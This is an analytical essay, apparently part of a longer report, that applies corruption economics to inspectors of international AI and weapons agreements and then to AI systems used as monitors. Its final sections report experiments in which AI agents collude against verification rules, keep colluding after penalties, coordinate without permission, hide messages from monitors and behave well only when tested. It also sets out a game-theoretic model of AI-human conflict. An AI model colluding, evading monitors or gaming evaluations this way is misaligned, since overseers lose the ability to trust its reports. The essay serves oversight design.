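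Monitoring by villagers may have reduced corruption more where it was the only check. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, built on Olken's experiment and found that participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages without a government audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages with one. They argue that people put less effort into monitoring when they expect an effective official to do it. Two inspectors can likewise each leave the search to the other, so a principal cannot just add up the effects of two kinds of monitoring.

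### When the audited firm pays the auditor

The auditors in Java and Brazil worked for the government, but in many industries the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire a private firm to measure their emissions three times a year and report the results to the regulator. In an experiment described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

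Under the usual system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, often less than the cost of taking all the measurements. Many auditors evidently reported readings they had never taken. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but independent readings showed 59% above it. The false readings clustered just below the limit.

Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning the auditors. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees, but the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 and the most accurate half received 52,500.

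| Plants | Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | Independent readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

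The plants, especially the dirtiest ones, responded by polluting less. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. It usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but seldom when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More truthful reports changed the plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

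The experiment supports Acemoglu's argument that auditors hide bad news to keep their clients. It also supports Kofman and Lawarrée's proposal to have outsiders check some of the reports. Rewarding auditors for reporting violations can encourage them to invent some. The accuracy bonus avoids this problem because an auditor who invented a violation would lose money when the second reading showed a clean plant.

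Because each plant in the reform group got the whole package, the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but no randomly chosen group got the other reforms without it. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have helped, arguing that without checks, auditors would have kept the extra money or passed it back to the plants. They did not test this directly, but it fits the evidence from Ghana.

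### Corruption that moves or returns

Officials under pressure can switch to kinds of corruption that nobody is checking. Olken's auditors examined accounts and construction but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. These are large increases, since about 30% of all households had a member working on the road.

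Olken leans towards seeing the hiring of relatives as a substitute for theft, though he does not consider the evidence conclusive. Two findings count against the alternative explanation that project heads hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. Audits did not significantly increase hiring of other people with many social ties, and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. If Olken is right, the drop in missing money overstates the drop in corruption. An agency that audits only what is easy to check should expect some corruption to move elsewhere.

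The effects can also fade. In Buenos Aires, the prices hospitals paid rose again after the first nine months, though they stayed 10% below their original level. Avis and colleagues cite a study of Puerto Rico by Bobonis and others, in which audits published shortly before an election reduced corruption, but the reduction disappeared in later rounds. Avis and colleagues stress that Brazil chose which places to audit at random, so politicians could not anticipate audits.

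Monitors may become easier to bribe over time. Olken warns that villages could build relationships with auditors who return repeatedly, and suggests rotating auditors or combining less frequent audits with heavier penalties. Duflo and colleagues raise the same concern about the engineers who repeated the auditors' readings. Olken measured a single round of projects, and the Gujarat experiment lasted two years, so neither study could show whether monitors stay honest over a career.

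### From small bribes to large temptations

None of these studies gives convincing evidence that higher pay reduces corruption when detection is unlikely. The most direct evidence comes from Ghana, where corruption increased. The evidence from Buenos Aires suggests that higher pay can help when there is a moderate chance of detection. A principal with a fixed budget should therefore fund audits whose findings can get officials fired before raising salaries to give officials more to lose.

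These studies are harder to apply to an official who receives one enormous offer in a lifetime, because the bribes that economists can measure are mostly small and frequent. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's agriculture college, where Foltz works, describes a six-day truck journey in West Africa with 60 checkpoints and about $200 in bribes, or roughly $3 a stop.

Suppose an officer takes 5,000 bribes of $3 a year, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to dismissal. The officer will almost certainly lose the job within the year, and a stake of $3,000 in keeping it is enough to make each bribe unattractive ($3/0.001). A single bribe of $15,000 would bring in the same money, but deterring it would take a stake of $15 million if the chance of dismissal were the same. A salary that stops petty bribery may therefore not deter a large bribe.

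For the same reason, a good record on small bribes is weak evidence that an official would refuse a large one. In Levine and colleagues' model of elections, corrupt politicians turn down small bribes so they can stay in office until a large one comes along. Researchers who count frequent, minor payments would record these politicians as honest.

Cutting theft from road projects by 30% is worthwhile, even though most of the theft continues, because each stolen dollar does limited harm. If one false report could cause a disaster, even Gujarat's 80% reduction would leave a fifth of the danger. Gujarat's auditors were also competing for fees of about $900, while a plant with millions at risk could offer an auditor far more than any accuracy bonus.

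The findings about incentives probably apply to a global security body better than the numbers do. Auditors have a reason to please whoever hires them, and officials can exploit whatever nobody checks. Both problems exist whatever the size of the bribe, but higher stakes make them worse because people have more reason to look for gaps in the monitoring and more money to spend on exploiting them.

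## What do the models imply for an international security body run by states?

Suppose states set up a body to inspect for catastrophic weapons or dangerous AI development and to stop what it finds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat such inspections. If the state used $10 million of that to bribe one inspector, and the chance of exposure were 5%, Becker and Stigler's formula would require a stake of $190 million.

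Economists built their models for police officers, tax inspectors and company auditors, so applying them to this body is inference, though with some support. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), conclude that states can control an international organisation about as well as a government can control its own agencies, and by similar means. The economist Roland Vaubel was less optimistic in an article the same year, because voters are further removed from international organisations and have less reason to watch them. Neither view addresses the main difficulty here, which is that the states directing the body are also the states it polices.

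### States as principals and suspects

The principal at the plant wanted to know about every violation, but the members of a security body want to know about one another's violations and may want to hide their own. A member with something to hide does not need to bribe anyone if it can cut the budget, reject the inspector or vote down the inspection. No court can routinely overrule that member, since the International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

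How much one member can interfere depends on how the members share control. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, distinguishes multiple principals from a collective principal. Multiple principals can reward or penalise an agent separately, as Congress and the president can with an American government agency. The members of a collective principal must agree before giving orders. The UN Security Council works this way, because a resolution needs nine of its fifteen votes and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

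After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Once the Council's members disagreed, none of them could redirect it. The United States objected when UNSCOM set up its own intelligence-analysis unit, and Russia objected when it set up a unit to uncover concealment, but UNSCOM went ahead with both. In 1998 France and Russia complained that the inspectors were too aggressive. Both wanted sanctions on Iraq to end, France so that it could trade with Iraq and Russia so that it could collect billions in Iraqi debt. UNSCOM refused to change its approach without an instruction from the whole Council.

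A veto therefore protects whatever the members agreed at the start. This helps if the founding rules already authorise inspections, but does harm if every inspection needs fresh agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop states from building AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The United States and China would initially make up its Executive Council. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, would need the consent of both, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. The models imply that this rule is better, because a violator would need many allies to stop an inspection.

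Scher and colleagues partly compensate by having the United States and China each run its own verification programme. Medium-sized AI training runs would also need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so a developer that wanted to hide something would have to corrupt both inspectors. But if the two governments agreed to break the limits together, the other members could rely only on their own intelligence services.

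The members may also need to correct the body. *Regaining control of errant agents*, which compares the European Commission with the World Health Organization, argues that states' ability to do this depends on how they monitor the organisation, how fragmented it is, and whether they can credibly threaten sanctions. In the draft treaty, the Executive Council can recall the director only by consensus, so either member could protect a director who secretly worked for it.

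### Inspectors with two employers

UNSCOM's staff did not have to sign the usual UN documents forbidding them to represent their home countries. In 1998 and 1999, credible evidence emerged that the United States had sent intelligence officers into Iraq with the inspectors and that the officers had planted listening devices. The United States did not need to bribe these officers because they already worked for it.

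In the models' terms, a home government is an unusually efficient briber. In the plant example, a fifth of every bribe was lost in transfer, but a government can reward an inspector with a promotion or a good job on return, and little of the value is lost. It can also compensate an inspector who is dismissed. An inspector with a stake of 1,200 and a 0.05 chance of exposure would refuse bribes worth up to 60. If the home government promised a job that would replace 900 of that stake, the inspector would refuse only bribes worth up to 15.

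Staff of international organisations usually have legal immunity for their official acts. This stops a state from jailing an inspector for an unwelcome finding, but it also protects a corrupt inspector from prison unless the head of the organisation waives the immunity.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose staff had to follow the UN's ordinary rules on neutrality. Staff could pass information to member states only through authorised channels. The Council also abolished the post of deputy chairman, which an American had always held.

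The United States put this design under pressure in 2002 and 2003, when it wanted a report that Iraq was in breach. A chapter by Hawkins and colleagues cites the Iraq inspectors as agents with little autonomy, because the United States and other Council members pressured them constantly. Tierney, who co-wrote the chapter, later concluded that the United States could do very little to change the inspectors' official reports. After the invasion, thousands of American-led staff searched for banned weapons and found none, which supports his view that the inspectors did their job well. However, the pressure in this case was to report a violation, and an inspector who resists that might still take money to hide a real breach.

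### Rare violations and one chance to stop them

Few states would be hiding a forbidden programme at any one time, so even a small error rate would make most reports of violations false. Suppose one site in 1,000 hides a violation, and an inspection detects 90% of violations but wrongly reports 1% of innocent sites. In 100,000 inspections, 90 reports would be true and 999 would be false. A reward for each report would go mostly to inspectors who were mistaken or lying, unless someone tested the evidence first.

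Rewarding inspectors only for proven violations creates the opposite problem, because an honest inspector might never find one. If a search took effort worth 1, the reward would have to be about 1,100 to make searching worthwhile. Staged violations, as in Rahman's model, would give inspectors something to find more often.

If a violation could cause an irreversible catastrophe, detection helps only if it comes before the project is finished, whereas a tax authority that misses a cheat this year may catch the same person next year. Suppose the chance of exposure is 5% a month. A six-month project then has a 26% chance of being exposed before it is finished, and a two-year project has a 71% chance. Slowing violators down can therefore do as much good as better inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends making violations vastly more expensive,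 for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

### What inspection games leave out

Arms control has its own mathematical literature on how often to inspect. Von Stengel (2014) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation that they have an incentive to break. *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes a game with two players, the inspector and the inspected party. Bribery cannot occur in such a game because there is no separate principal whom the inspector could betray.

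An invented example shows how much this matters. A state gains 40 from a violation that nobody reports and loses 100 from one that an inspector reports. If the body inspects a share q of sites, and every inspection of a guilty site leads to a report, violations do not pay when

100q ≥ 40(1 − q), that is, q ≥ 40/140

or about 29%. Now suppose that some inspectors will stay silent for a bribe of 30, while the others refuse it and report the violation.

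| Share of inspectors who take the bribe | Share of sites the body must inspect |
|---|---|
| 0% | 29% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 90% | 98% |
| 100% | no share is enough |

A state that pays the bribe still gains 10 from the violation, so if every inspector takes bribes, even inspecting every site would not deter it. If few inspectors are corrupt, a model that assumes they are all honest is only slightly wrong, provided the state cannot choose who inspects it.

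### Pay, pensions and deposits

Higher pay and a forfeitable pension give an inspector more to lose by taking a bribe. But if dismissal for corruption would cost an inspector $3 million in future pay and pension, deterring a $10 million bribe would require at least a 77% chance of exposure, even if the body confiscated the money. Pay can therefore discourage small favours but not a large bribe from a state. It also deters some inspectors less than others, because an AI specialist who could earn more at a company would be no worse off financially after dismissal. And if a state could get an inspector's pension cancelled by inventing misconduct, it could threaten honest inspectors too.

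States have far more to lose than inspectors, so each member could post a deposit. But if a state forfeits its deposit for breaking the treaty, it will pay more to suppress a report of the breach. If a report would otherwise cost a state $5 billion, a $10 billion deposit raises the most it would pay to suppress the report to $15 billion. The members could instead confiscate the deposit only for corrupting an inspector. With a 20% chance of exposure, that would add $2 billion to the expected cost of a bribe and so reduce what the state would offer.

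Members who would share a forfeited deposit have a reason to invent an offence, as does an employer who holds a worker's bond. A deposit also cannot stop a state from openly leaving the treaty unless staying in is worth more to that state than breaking out. Myerson derived the same condition for governors who might rebel. If a state expected a weapon to give it lasting military dominance, perhaps no deposit would be large enough to keep it in.

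Scher and colleagues' draft includes something close to a deposit. States would have to move all but small clusters of AI chips to declared sites, where other members could disable them more easily, and the Executive Council could order a violator to give up hardware. Each state would have chips to forfeit, but they would remain on its own territory, where it could seize them first.

### Laboratories and rotation

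When the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends a sample for outside analysis, at least two approved laboratories test it, along with control samples whose contents the organisation knows. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, also uses a network of laboratories in its member states. A second laboratory increases the number of people a violator has to bribe, and the control samples increase the chance of exposing a laboratory that makes up its results.

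Splitting a sample between two laboratories fails if someone tampered with it before the split, or if both laboratories answer to allied governments. The organisation should also keep a sealed portion, because laboratories have less reason to be honest once nobody can repeat the test.

In AI inspections, the equivalent of a sample is a copy of the training code, the data or the model itself. Copies do not run out, but states fear that they will be stolen. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could not take data or storage devices away from a training site, although the state would have to hand over copies of the model on request. A second team could therefore test the model independently, but might have to return to the site to check the code and data, which the host could have altered by then. The first team could make such changes detectable by recording a cryptographic hash of the code and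 data, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the files.

Rotating inspectors makes promises of future favours harder to believe, but it loses much of its value if states can reject inspectors. Scher and colleagues would let both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection approve the team. Suppose 10 of 100 available inspectors are corrupt, and the inspected state knows which. The chance that a random team of two is entirely corrupt is 0.9%. If the inspected state can reject 80 of the honest inspectors, the chance rises to 24%. Requiring the requesting state's approval helps only if that state can tell which inspectors to distrust. A safer rule would limit each state to a few rejections.

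### Insiders who report their own government

The physicist Joseph Rotblat argued that treaties should give citizens the right and the duty to report violations by their own governments. He called this societal verification. In the models, it increases the chance of exposure by adding witnesses whom the violator has to keep quiet.

Suppose 500 people know about a hidden programme, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one will report it that year. If threats reduce each person's chance to 0.05%, the chance of at least one report drops to 22%. If only ten people know and there are no threats, it is 5%. Societal verification is therefore much better at exposing a large weapons plant than a small research team.

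Scher and colleagues note that nothing in the IAEA's safeguards protects an informant from their own government. Their draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage, and cancels any contract that would silence them. They mention paying whistleblowers as a possible addition but warn that states may see this as paying citizens to betray their country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has told inspectors, so they can recognise a lie.

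Two other provisions in the draft could discourage informants. The draft lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews, supposedly to prevent misconduct, but few people would accuse their government in front of its officials. It also requires credible information about a violation before a challenge inspection, so the inspectors' arrival could suggest that someone has talked. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model implies that the body should also inspect some sites without a tip.

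National intelligence can similarly protect an employee who reports a violation, because the state may not know whether the evidence came from the employee or a satellite. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But these agencies can also withhold evidence to protect an ally. Letting the international body do its own spying would avoid that dependence but would expose states to new intelligence risks.

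### Limits on what the body can seize

An inspectorate that has weapons designs, powerful AI models or its own armed force is worth capturing. Limits on what its staff can take, such as the ban on removing data from training sites, reduce the gain from betrayal. The body could also divide access to its most sensitive material among several officials.

Information is difficult to limit because the member states want it too. The draft treaty's technical body would have to share everything it learned with the United States and China. That would stop its director from hiding findings from either government, but it would also give both a reason to use inspections for spying, as the United States did in Iraq. Companies also fear what inspections could reveal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that American drug companies lobbied against inspections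 under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for fear of losing trade secrets.

If the limits are too strict, the body cannot do its job. Inspectors who are not allowed to see the training code cannot tell whether it breaks the rules, and a body that cannot use force depends on its members to stop a violation. UNMOVIC could only monitor and report, and in 2003 the permanent members of the Security Council disagreed about whether existing resolutions allowed them to use force.

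### What current proposals include

Proposals for AI agreements focus much more on cheating by states than on corruption among inspectors. Scher and colleagues plan how to deal with secret chips, hidden research and retaliation against whistleblowers, but the articles on governing bodies, inspections and disputes in their proposed agreement contain no rule on inspectors who take bribes. Some of their provisions, such as the parallel American and Chinese checks, would still make bribery harder.

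Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is at a much earlier stage. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced on 30 November that Britain would seek the agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The compact's four guardrails would be human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, checks on developers by independent experts, and public confidence that AI is used for good. The announcement does not propose an international inspectorate or mention corrupt inspectors. It also does not specify who would choose and pay the experts. In Gujarat, who chose and paid pollution auditors had a large effect on whether they told the truth.

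Britain may struggle to get even this much. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that it needs the support of the United States and China. An inspectorate could take much longer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats inspections by an international AI agency as a long-term goal, and notes that the IAEA agreed on its inspection model only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

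Judging by Iraq, states that create an inspectorate should settle its safeguards against corruption at the start. The Security Council was united when it wrote UNSCOM's mandate in 1991, but after 1995 its permanent members rarely agreed on new instructions. States would find it easier to agree on who appoints inspectors and who can dismiss them before any state knows which inspector is about to visit it.

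## Do the models still apply when the enforcer is an AI system?

Governments have begun to give AI systems small parts of enforcement work. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, cite a tool from Brazil's federal comptroller that flags suspicious tenders, and an AI bot that Albania appointed as a minister in 2025 to tackle corruption. An international security body might use AI to read logs from thousands of computer chips. A state with something to hide would then want to corrupt the software as well as the staff.

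The economic models apply only if the enforcer values something the principal can take away, and is still the same individual when the principal takes it. The enforcer must also have some idea of how likely exposure is, and must have different goals from the other monitors. Human inspectors usually meet these conditions without anyone arranging it, but AI systems may not.

### Something to lose

An AI inspector that cannot own or spend money would gain nothing from a cash bribe and lose nothing from a fine. The plant owner would have to bribe it with something that serves its goals, such as computing power, and the principal would have to deter it by threatening to take such things away.

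In experiments, AI models respond to deposits and rewards. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a scheme for AI agents that control machines such as robots. Each agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins. A colluder can report its partners anonymously by paying a second deposit, which it gets back if the report proves true. The first to file a valid report also collects its partners' honesty deposits. The scheme combines Becker and Stigler's bond with a reward for informants.

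In a simulation, ten agents competed for tasks worth 100 each, and two to five of them could collude by reserving tasks for one another or blocking the other agents. Without a deposit, all three language models tested always colluded. When the models' answers were least random, Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. When the answers were most random, collusion by all three fell close to zero only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000. Anonymity and rewards for reporting also reduced collusion. At a deposit of 1,000, removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85%. Without rewards for reporting, DeepSeek's rate was still 53% at a deposit of 4,000.

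However, these models had no money. They were playing a game whose payoffs the researchers had described, so the results show that the models can follow stated incentives. A system with its own goals might not care about losing a deposit.

### A gap in the deposit theorem

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that reporting is better than colluding, whatever the other colluders do, if the deposit is at least half the total profit from the tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each of which pays 10 and costs 4 to carry out, for a profit of 6. Two colluders who split the tasks evenly earn 300 each. The minimum deposit is also 300, so a colluder who reports its partner collects 300.

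But in the same model, colluders can also skip work and still be paid. If each colluder skips half of its 50 tasks, it saves another 100, which makes colluding worth 400. An earlier version of the condition includes this saving, but the final formula omits it, so the deposit is too small. With three or more colluders, a deposit of 300 would be enough in this example, because the reporter collects at least two deposits.

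The proof also assumes that every reporter receives the reward, although the scheme pays only the first. A colluder that is certain to report after its partner gains nothing by reporting, so reporting is not always strictly better.

A larger deposit would fix the first problem, and the race to report may create enough distrust even without a strict proof. The theorem's other assumptions are harder to satisfy. Liu and colleagues assume that the manager who judges the reports is honest and that each agent cares only about its own earnings. If two colluders pool their earnings, a report only moves 300 from one to the other, while colluding earns them at least 600 together, so raising the deposit would not give them a reason to report.

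### Copies as fellow monitors

Copies of one AI model may have this kind of shared interest. The two inspectors at the plant reported honestly because each could gain 41 at the other's expense. If both were copies that cared only about their combined payoff, neither would gain by betraying the other, and they would take the bribe.

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) consider how five remedies for collusion among people might work on AI agents: sanctions, leniency, audits, market design and governance. They ran no experiments. They warn that agents built on the same model are more likely to settle on the same plan without communicating, and recommend mixing models from different developers. Mixing models would also help guard against honest mistakes, since two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same evidence.

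Keeping the agents apart may be difficult. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated and coordinated without permission.

### Collusion that outlasts its incentive

In most of the economic models, an enforcer stops colluding as soon as collusion is no longer profitable. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether AI agents do the same. Two agents repeatedly checked each other's programming work. Under the rules, an agent could accept the other's work only after reading the complete log, but logs ran to thousands of characters and each message could hold only 200, so the agents should have rejected everything. However, they earned 10 points for each correct verdict on the work itself, so accepting work based on a summary usually earned them more points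 than rejecting it.

Cahyono treated a pair as colluding once both agents had accepted in two rounds. He then saved 15 such histories for each of three models and resumed every history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents went on accepting:

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
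| Agents told that rewards had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each breach | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stopped and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received rewards did not collude. The penalty cancelled the 10 points for a correct verdict and applied to every breach, so accepting no longer brought a net gain. Two of the three models mostly continued even when an audit message named the violation.

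Replacing one agent with a fresh copy did not reliably end collusion. After rewards stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining colluder still did in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. Copies of the same model can therefore behave very differently if they remember different things. While rewards continued, the newcomer often joined in. GPT-6-Luna pairs resumed colluding within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs. Rotating staff and mixing models therefore do little to prevent collusion while the incentive remains.

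This collusion was mild. The agents could not do what the rule required, and accepting a summary was a sensible workaround. When Cahyono allowed them to send complete logs and planted faulty work, the colluders accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. He also studied only one game, and only pairs that had already colluded. Still, a principal who discovers collusion between AI monitors should probably wipe their memories as well as change their incentives. Partial wipes often failed in the experiment, so the principal should save a copy of the record as evidence and then delete all of it.

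### Punishing an agent that can be replaced

A human inspector dismissed for corruption is still the same person and has a damaged reputation. But Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change 1% of a banned AI model's parameters and bring it back under a new name. There is no accepted standard for when a modified model counts as a new one. Leniency is also less effective, because immunity is worth little to an agent that can escape punishment by being reset.

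Frequent replacement also makes the threat of losing future pay a weaker deterrent. In the earlier efficiency-wage example, an inspector offered bribes worth 60 a year needed a premium of 120 a year if 5% of inspectors left each year. If the principal replaced its AI inspectors every six months on average, the same formula would give a premium of 2,460 a year. This assumes that the AI doesn't care what happens to its successor. If it does, the principal could make the successor forfeit something instead.

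Penalising the company that runs the system may be more practical, since a company has assets and a lasting identity. The usual models of corporate liability would then apply. However, Idowu and colleagues warn that collusion can be very hard to trace to a particular agent or training decision, and that a company may be punished for behaviour it never programmed. In a security body, the company might also answer to the state under inspection.

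Penalties can work differently if the developer applies them during training. Idowu and colleagues describe a study by Chica and others of pricing algorithms that learned by trial and error. The researchers penalised prices above the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. The penalty changed what the algorithms learned to do, so it was more like training staff than fining them.

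### Testing the same inspector again and again

AI systems have one large advantage for the principal, who can test a saved system as often as they like. Cahyono could return to the same moment in a conversation and see what the agents did under different conditions, which nobody can do with a human inspector. Strulovici's laboratories, by contrast, had no reason to be honest once there was no blood left to test.

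Suppose the principal tests an AI inspector with 3,000 staged bribes in varied settings, more than most human inspectors will face in a career. If the AI accepted one bribe in 1,000 on average, it would have less than a 5% chance of refusing them all.

The result holds only for bribes like the staged ones, and only if the inspector cannot tell that they are staged. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites research showing that AI models may hide their goals during safety evaluations and behave well only when tested. Repeated tests also reveal more about the inspector than about the plant. If the owner has falsified the photographs, a thousand runs on them may all give the wrong answer.

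The chance of detecting collusion in real work is harder to estimate. A principal can record every message and action of an AI agent, which would be impossible with a person. But Idowu and colleagues note that language models can hide messages in ordinary text, and that agents may learn what monitors look for and avoid it. Agents with similar training may also act alike without any agreement, so a suspicious pattern does not prove collusion. Becker and Stigler's formula is of little use if the principal can't tell whether the chance of detection is 1% or 50%.

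### Training instead of selecting guardians

Training a model to be honest is the AI counterpart of finding Hurwicz's rare intervenors, who uphold the rules out of conviction. A developer who succeeded could copy that model into every enforcement post.

The copies would share any hidden flaw as well. Suppose a body employs 1,000 human inspectors, each with an independent 1% chance of being corrupt. About ten will be corrupt, and the others may catch them. If the body instead uses 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, there is a 99% chance that none are corrupt and a 1% chance that all of them are. The average number of corrupt inspectors is still ten, but if the model is flawed, no honest inspector is left to report the problem.

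A model's behaviour may also depend on the institution it works in. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru simulated governments in which 21 to 28 AI agents played institutions such as the treasury, parliament and courts. They tested six models in three kinds of government, running each combination 8 to 12 times, and used a separate AI judge to look for corruption in 28,112 transcript segments. On a sample of 200 segments, human raters agreed with 82% of the judge's findings of corruption, and the judge found 74% of the cases the humans identified.

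The table gives the share of runs with at least one clear case of what the study calls core corruption, such as bribery, theft or favouritism. The government names are the study's labels for simplified designs.

| Model | "Communist" (centralised) | "Socialist" (mixed economy) | "Federal" (separated powers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 10% | 0% | 60% |
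| Qwen3.5-4b | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that, except for AI models that fail almost everywhere, the structure of government matters more than the choice of model. Their figures for core corruption do not clearly support this. GPT-5-mini and Claude differ by 65 percentage points in the centralised government, while the largest difference between governments for either model is 60 points. The results support the claim better on a broader measure that includes offences such as obstructing audits. The governments also differ in their size, institutions and economies, so the study cannot show which feature reduced corruption. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru also conclude that light safeguards do not reliably prevent severe failures, but their table of safeguard tests contains no scores.

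The results for Claude show that a good record in one institution may not carry over to another. A security body should therefore test an AI inspector in the role it will have, with the same colleagues and powers.

### Could AI systems own a stake?

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. They want to prevent violent conflict between people and AI systems whose goals differ from ours, but these rights would also give an AI inspector something to forfeit.

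They argue that the threat of punishment cannot deter an AI system that already expects its developer to shut it down or retrain it. In their model, people and the AI each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

A promise not to delete the AI might help, but Salib and Goldstein consider this unreliable. Suppose people exploit the AI but treat it well enough that its payoff is 1,500 and theirs is 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would give it 1,000, and people prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000. But if a lone attacker could gain only 3,999, there would not be enough to give the AI 1,000 and people 3,000. People also give something up for as long as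 they keep the promise, so the AI has reason to expect them to break it.

Trade is different because both sides gain. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more than the 5,000 gained from an attack. Courts can enforce these small contracts, but an attack might leave no court to enforce an agreement not to attack. Property rights matter because the AI's owner can now legally take whatever the AI earns. A deposit held by that owner would be unreliable for the same reason as the promises of Myerson's ruler, who could always gain by breaking them.

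The trade argument depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, so attacking is still more attractive. A 0.1% chance that trade breaks down after each exchange has the same effect.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge other problems. Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because neither side wants to be caught unprepared. An AI system could also use its wealth to become so powerful that it no longer needed to trade with people. They suggest withdrawing its rights if it uses its resources to become more dangerous, but someone would have to detect this and be able to enforce the penalty.

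Another drawback of letting an AI inspector own property is that an account the AI's owner could not seize would give the plant owner somewhere to send a bribe. A principal that can keep its AI inspectors from owning or receiving anything may be safer doing that than giving them a stake.
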